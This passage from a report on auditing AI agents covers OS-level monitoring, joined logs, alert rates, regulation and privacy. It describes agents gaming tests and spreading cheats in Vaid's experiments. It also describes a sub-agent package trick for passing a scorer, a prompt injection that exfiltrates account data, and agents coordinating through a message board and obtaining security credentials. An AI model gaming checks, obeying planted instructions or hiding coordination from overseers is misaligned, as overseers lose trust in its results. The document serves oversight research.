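Other projects are at an earlier stage. Agent Name Service ties an agent's name to an internet domain and lists registrations in a public log. The Linux Foundation took it on in November with the support of 11 organisations (3BL Media, *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service*, 2026), but its specifications are still drafts. In February, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It received more than 600 responses, but NIST's project to demonstrate the technology was still only planned in November (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026).

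### From a model's reply to a command

Even an agent's operator may have trouble reconstructing what the agent did, because the model's replies are usually in one log, while another log records only that some program opened a file. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) joins the two kinds of record by monitoring from the operating system. It reads the messages between agent and model where the computer encrypts or decrypts them, and records which programs start, which files they open and which network connections they make.

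AgentSight uses three clues to link a reply to its effects:

- It traces every program back to the program that started it, and so to the agent.
- It looks for actions that follow a reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- It matches details, such as a file name that appears in the reply and then in a command.

A second language model then reads the joined record and judges whether the actions fit the task. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send a file listing the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the attack. In another test, AgentSight traced delays among six coding agents to competition for the same files, which would be hard to see in any one agent's log.

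AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average. This slowdown is small, but Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the tool and three times without. They tested detection on individual cases, so they have no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The tool also covers only the machine it runs on. If an agent uploads a file to a shared service, AgentSight records the upload but not who downloads the file later.

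### Joining three logs

Suppose a company asks agent A17 to fix a program, and A17 creates a sub-agent, B4. The table merges A17's transcript with logs from a shared package store and the scorer.

| Time | Log | Agent | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Transcript | A17 | Runs 20 tests, of which 3 fail |
| 10:03:30 | Transcript | A17 | Creates B4 |
| 10:04:06 | Package store | B4 | Uploads version 2.1 of a package |
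| 10:06:40 | Transcript | A17 | Hands in the program unchanged |
| 10:07:01 | Package store | Scorer | Downloads version 2.1 |
| 10:07:03 | Scorer | A17 | All 20 tests pass |

Each log looks ordinary by itself. The store's log shows a permitted upload and a download, and the scorer's log shows a perfect result. The joined log shows that a program failed three tests, then passed them unchanged after the scorer loaded a package from A17's sub-agent. This doesn't prove cheating, because version 2.1 might correct a real fault in the package. The company can check whether it does by inspecting the package and scoring the same program with version 2.0.

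The join is also easy to break. If hundreds of agents shared one login, as OpenAI's did, the store's log would not identify B4. If B4's record did not name its parent, the upload would have no clear connection to A17's score. If the store's clock ran four minutes fast, the upload would appear to come after the score. US clock rules for trading are meant to limit this kind of problem.

Investigators would rely less on clocks if related records shared a number. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), the user's software, the agent and each outside service keep their own records and attach the same trace number to everything that follows from one request. Each record also points to the event that led to it. The service records the request as it arrived, so an investigator doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

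This proposal is an individual draft with no official standing. The IETF declined a first request for a session on the subject in July 2026, according to the document history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). It later held one at its San Francisco meeting, which Flanagan (2026) describes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*.

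Trace numbers track work that one agent openly hands to another. OpenAI's agents left messages for agents working on other tasks, so each task would have had its own number and no record would have linked them. An investigator would have had to connect the agents through the message board they all used.

### How many alarms are real

Joined logs give monitors more to check, but misconduct may be rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are bad. A check that catches 95% of bad runs and falsely flags 1% of good ones will flag about 9.5 bad runs and 100 good ones. Staff then apply a second check that keeps 90% of the flagged bad runs and 5% of the flagged good ones.

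| | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Alerts that are correct | Staff time at 30 minutes an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 55 hours |
| Both checks, independent | 8.6 | 5 | 63% | 7 hours |
| Both checks, half of the false alarms share a cause | 8.6 | 52 | 14% | 30 hours |

The second check misses about one more bad run but saves most of the staff's time, provided that the two checks make different mistakes. In the last row, they share some mistakes. Perhaps half of the false alarms come from network scans that the test allows, and both checks treat any scan as suspicious. The second check then keeps all 50 of those false alarms and removes 95% of the others. If it always repeated the first check's verdict, it would remove none.

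A second check on flagged runs can't catch a bad run that the first check missed. A company could run both checks on every run to catch more, but it would get more false alarms, and both checks might still miss the same runs. For example, if two monitors read the same reasoning, a mistaken claim in it may mislead both. A check that uses a separate record, such as the network log, is more likely to be independent.

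### Watching a group

The calculation so far treats each run separately, but alarms from several agents can be more informative together. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a hundred agents that opened the same file should produce about one false alarm. If the alarms are independent, eight or more would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. An overseer could investigate the file even if no single alarm was convincing. But an outage might also set off many alarms at once, so the overseer would have to rule that out first.

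Agents may also behave differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems from *ImpossibleBench* in which one test was wrong. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the wrong test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, which in most experiments also showed whether the system had accepted it. In the main experiment with live teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Nearly every agent that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record also cheated.

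| Situation | Agents that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | 4% of agents that saw only honest work |
| Saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% | No direct comparison |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | 32% after an empty record |
| New problem for a fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% after an empty record |
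| Had a cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% | 2% of agents with no cheating neighbour |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could copy it. A company that counted only accepted cheats would have thought the problem was solved. It would also need to log which agents had read the rejected code. Removing that code might work better, but Vaid has not yet tested this.

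Vaid planted one cheating agent in each of the 12 large networks and let each agent see the latest code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share ended at 12%. In smaller teams that received a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

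The results may not hold for every group of agents. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and began with a planted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The comparison between neighbours is also weaker evidence than the experiments in which Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only its label. In those experiments, the "accepted" label made copying much more likely.

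An agent can also come up with the first cheat itself, without a researcher planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library of accepted work. One agent found a way to make an unproven statement trivially true. The library automatically stored the fraudulent proofs, and other agents found them there.

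It is harder to tell how much OpenAI's agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent would have been unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so an agent that read the board may have cheated anyway. Vaid avoided this problem by deciding which agents saw a cheat. In either case, an overseer needs to know which agents read a shared file as well as which ones wrote to it.

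### Reports to regulators and other companies

Groups of agents may work across several organisations, and the law does little to connect those organisations' records. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically. Providers of these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for an investigation as slow as SEBI's into Jane Street. The Act also doesn't prescribe a common identifier for matching one company's logs with another's.

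Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. However, a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

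Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice for these developers allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how the Act's requirement applies to a model that a company has never released, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

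US reporting rules come mainly from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified on that ground. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting.

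Reports under these laws go to public authorities. A company like Hugging Face would benefit only if an authority received reports from both sides, noticed the connection and warned the company in time. Sharing information directly could be faster. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Hugging Face was not a member then, and victims of future attacks may not be AI developers.

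Companies could also exchange less than a full log. The stolen credentials and the server name eventually connected OpenAI's evidence with Hugging Face's. The two companies could, for instance, have converted these details into codes, compared the codes automatically, and opened their files only after a match. This would work well for long random passwords but would be less safe for server names, because someone could guess likely names and convert each one to check for a match.

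*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registration. The affected organisation plants distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the AI company searches its records for the session containing that text. A plain phrase is enough if nobody is trying to avoid detection. Against an adversary, the organisation plants text that can be recognised by its meaning, so it survives paraphrasing, and filtering it out makes the agent worse at its task. In experiments, detection was near-perfect when there was no adversary, and the version designed for adversaries showed good resistance to attacks. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

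### Objections to shared records

Linked records of agents' activity can reveal a lot about their users. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline might learn only that someone looked up a flight, but a complete record of the request would reveal the person's medical condition, budget and plan to leave their job.

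One remedy is for the agent to show a different identifier to each service, so that two shops can't combine their customer records. But two victims of the same agent couldn't combine their evidence either, unless a trusted party held the key that links the identifiers. FINRA's proposal for investors, which provides codes first and names on request, would be a reasonable compromise, but it relies on whoever holds the names to refuse improper requests.

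Businesses also have reason to object, because prompts and tool results often contain confidential information. Even the links between records can show how many steps a company's process has and which agents take part. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that the company keep the record and register only a hash, a short code calculated from the record that would reveal later changes to it. Outsiders could still learn that an interaction took place and when.

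This would also avoid creating a single store for thieves to target, though anyone who wanted to join the records would first have to collect them. Leaked identifiers are also dangerous because, as Chan and colleagues warn, an attacker who knows which services an agent often uses could plant malicious instructions there. The agents under investigation might attack the records too, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a security tool.

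The cost depends mostly on how many records a company keeps and how many alerts its staff must read. AgentSight's small slowdown doesn't reflect the cost of storage, staff time or keeping different systems' records compatible. Its test with six coding agents produced 3,153 events even after it merged related ones. A company could keep full records for the scorer and the services the scorer loads files from, and delete records of routine activity elsewhere much sooner.

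The hardest problem is agents whose operators don't want the agents to be recognised. A bank could require an identifier before it lets an agent move large sums, and a telephone company could require one before it lets an agent call people. Other services could limit how much an unidentified agent can do. Chan and colleagues favour such targeted requirements but would still let agents without identifiers use services. However, an agent can pose as a person using Chrome, and the holder of a valid identifier can lend it to someone else.

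An honest operator's agent might also leave out its identifier if the agent has to attach it. The operator's network gateway could add the identifier to every outgoing request instead, but that would have helped in July only if it had covered requests sent through Artifactory. If someone runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer, there may be no gateway and no AI company with records to search. The affected organisation would then have to rely on its own logs and what the police could learn from internet and payment companies.
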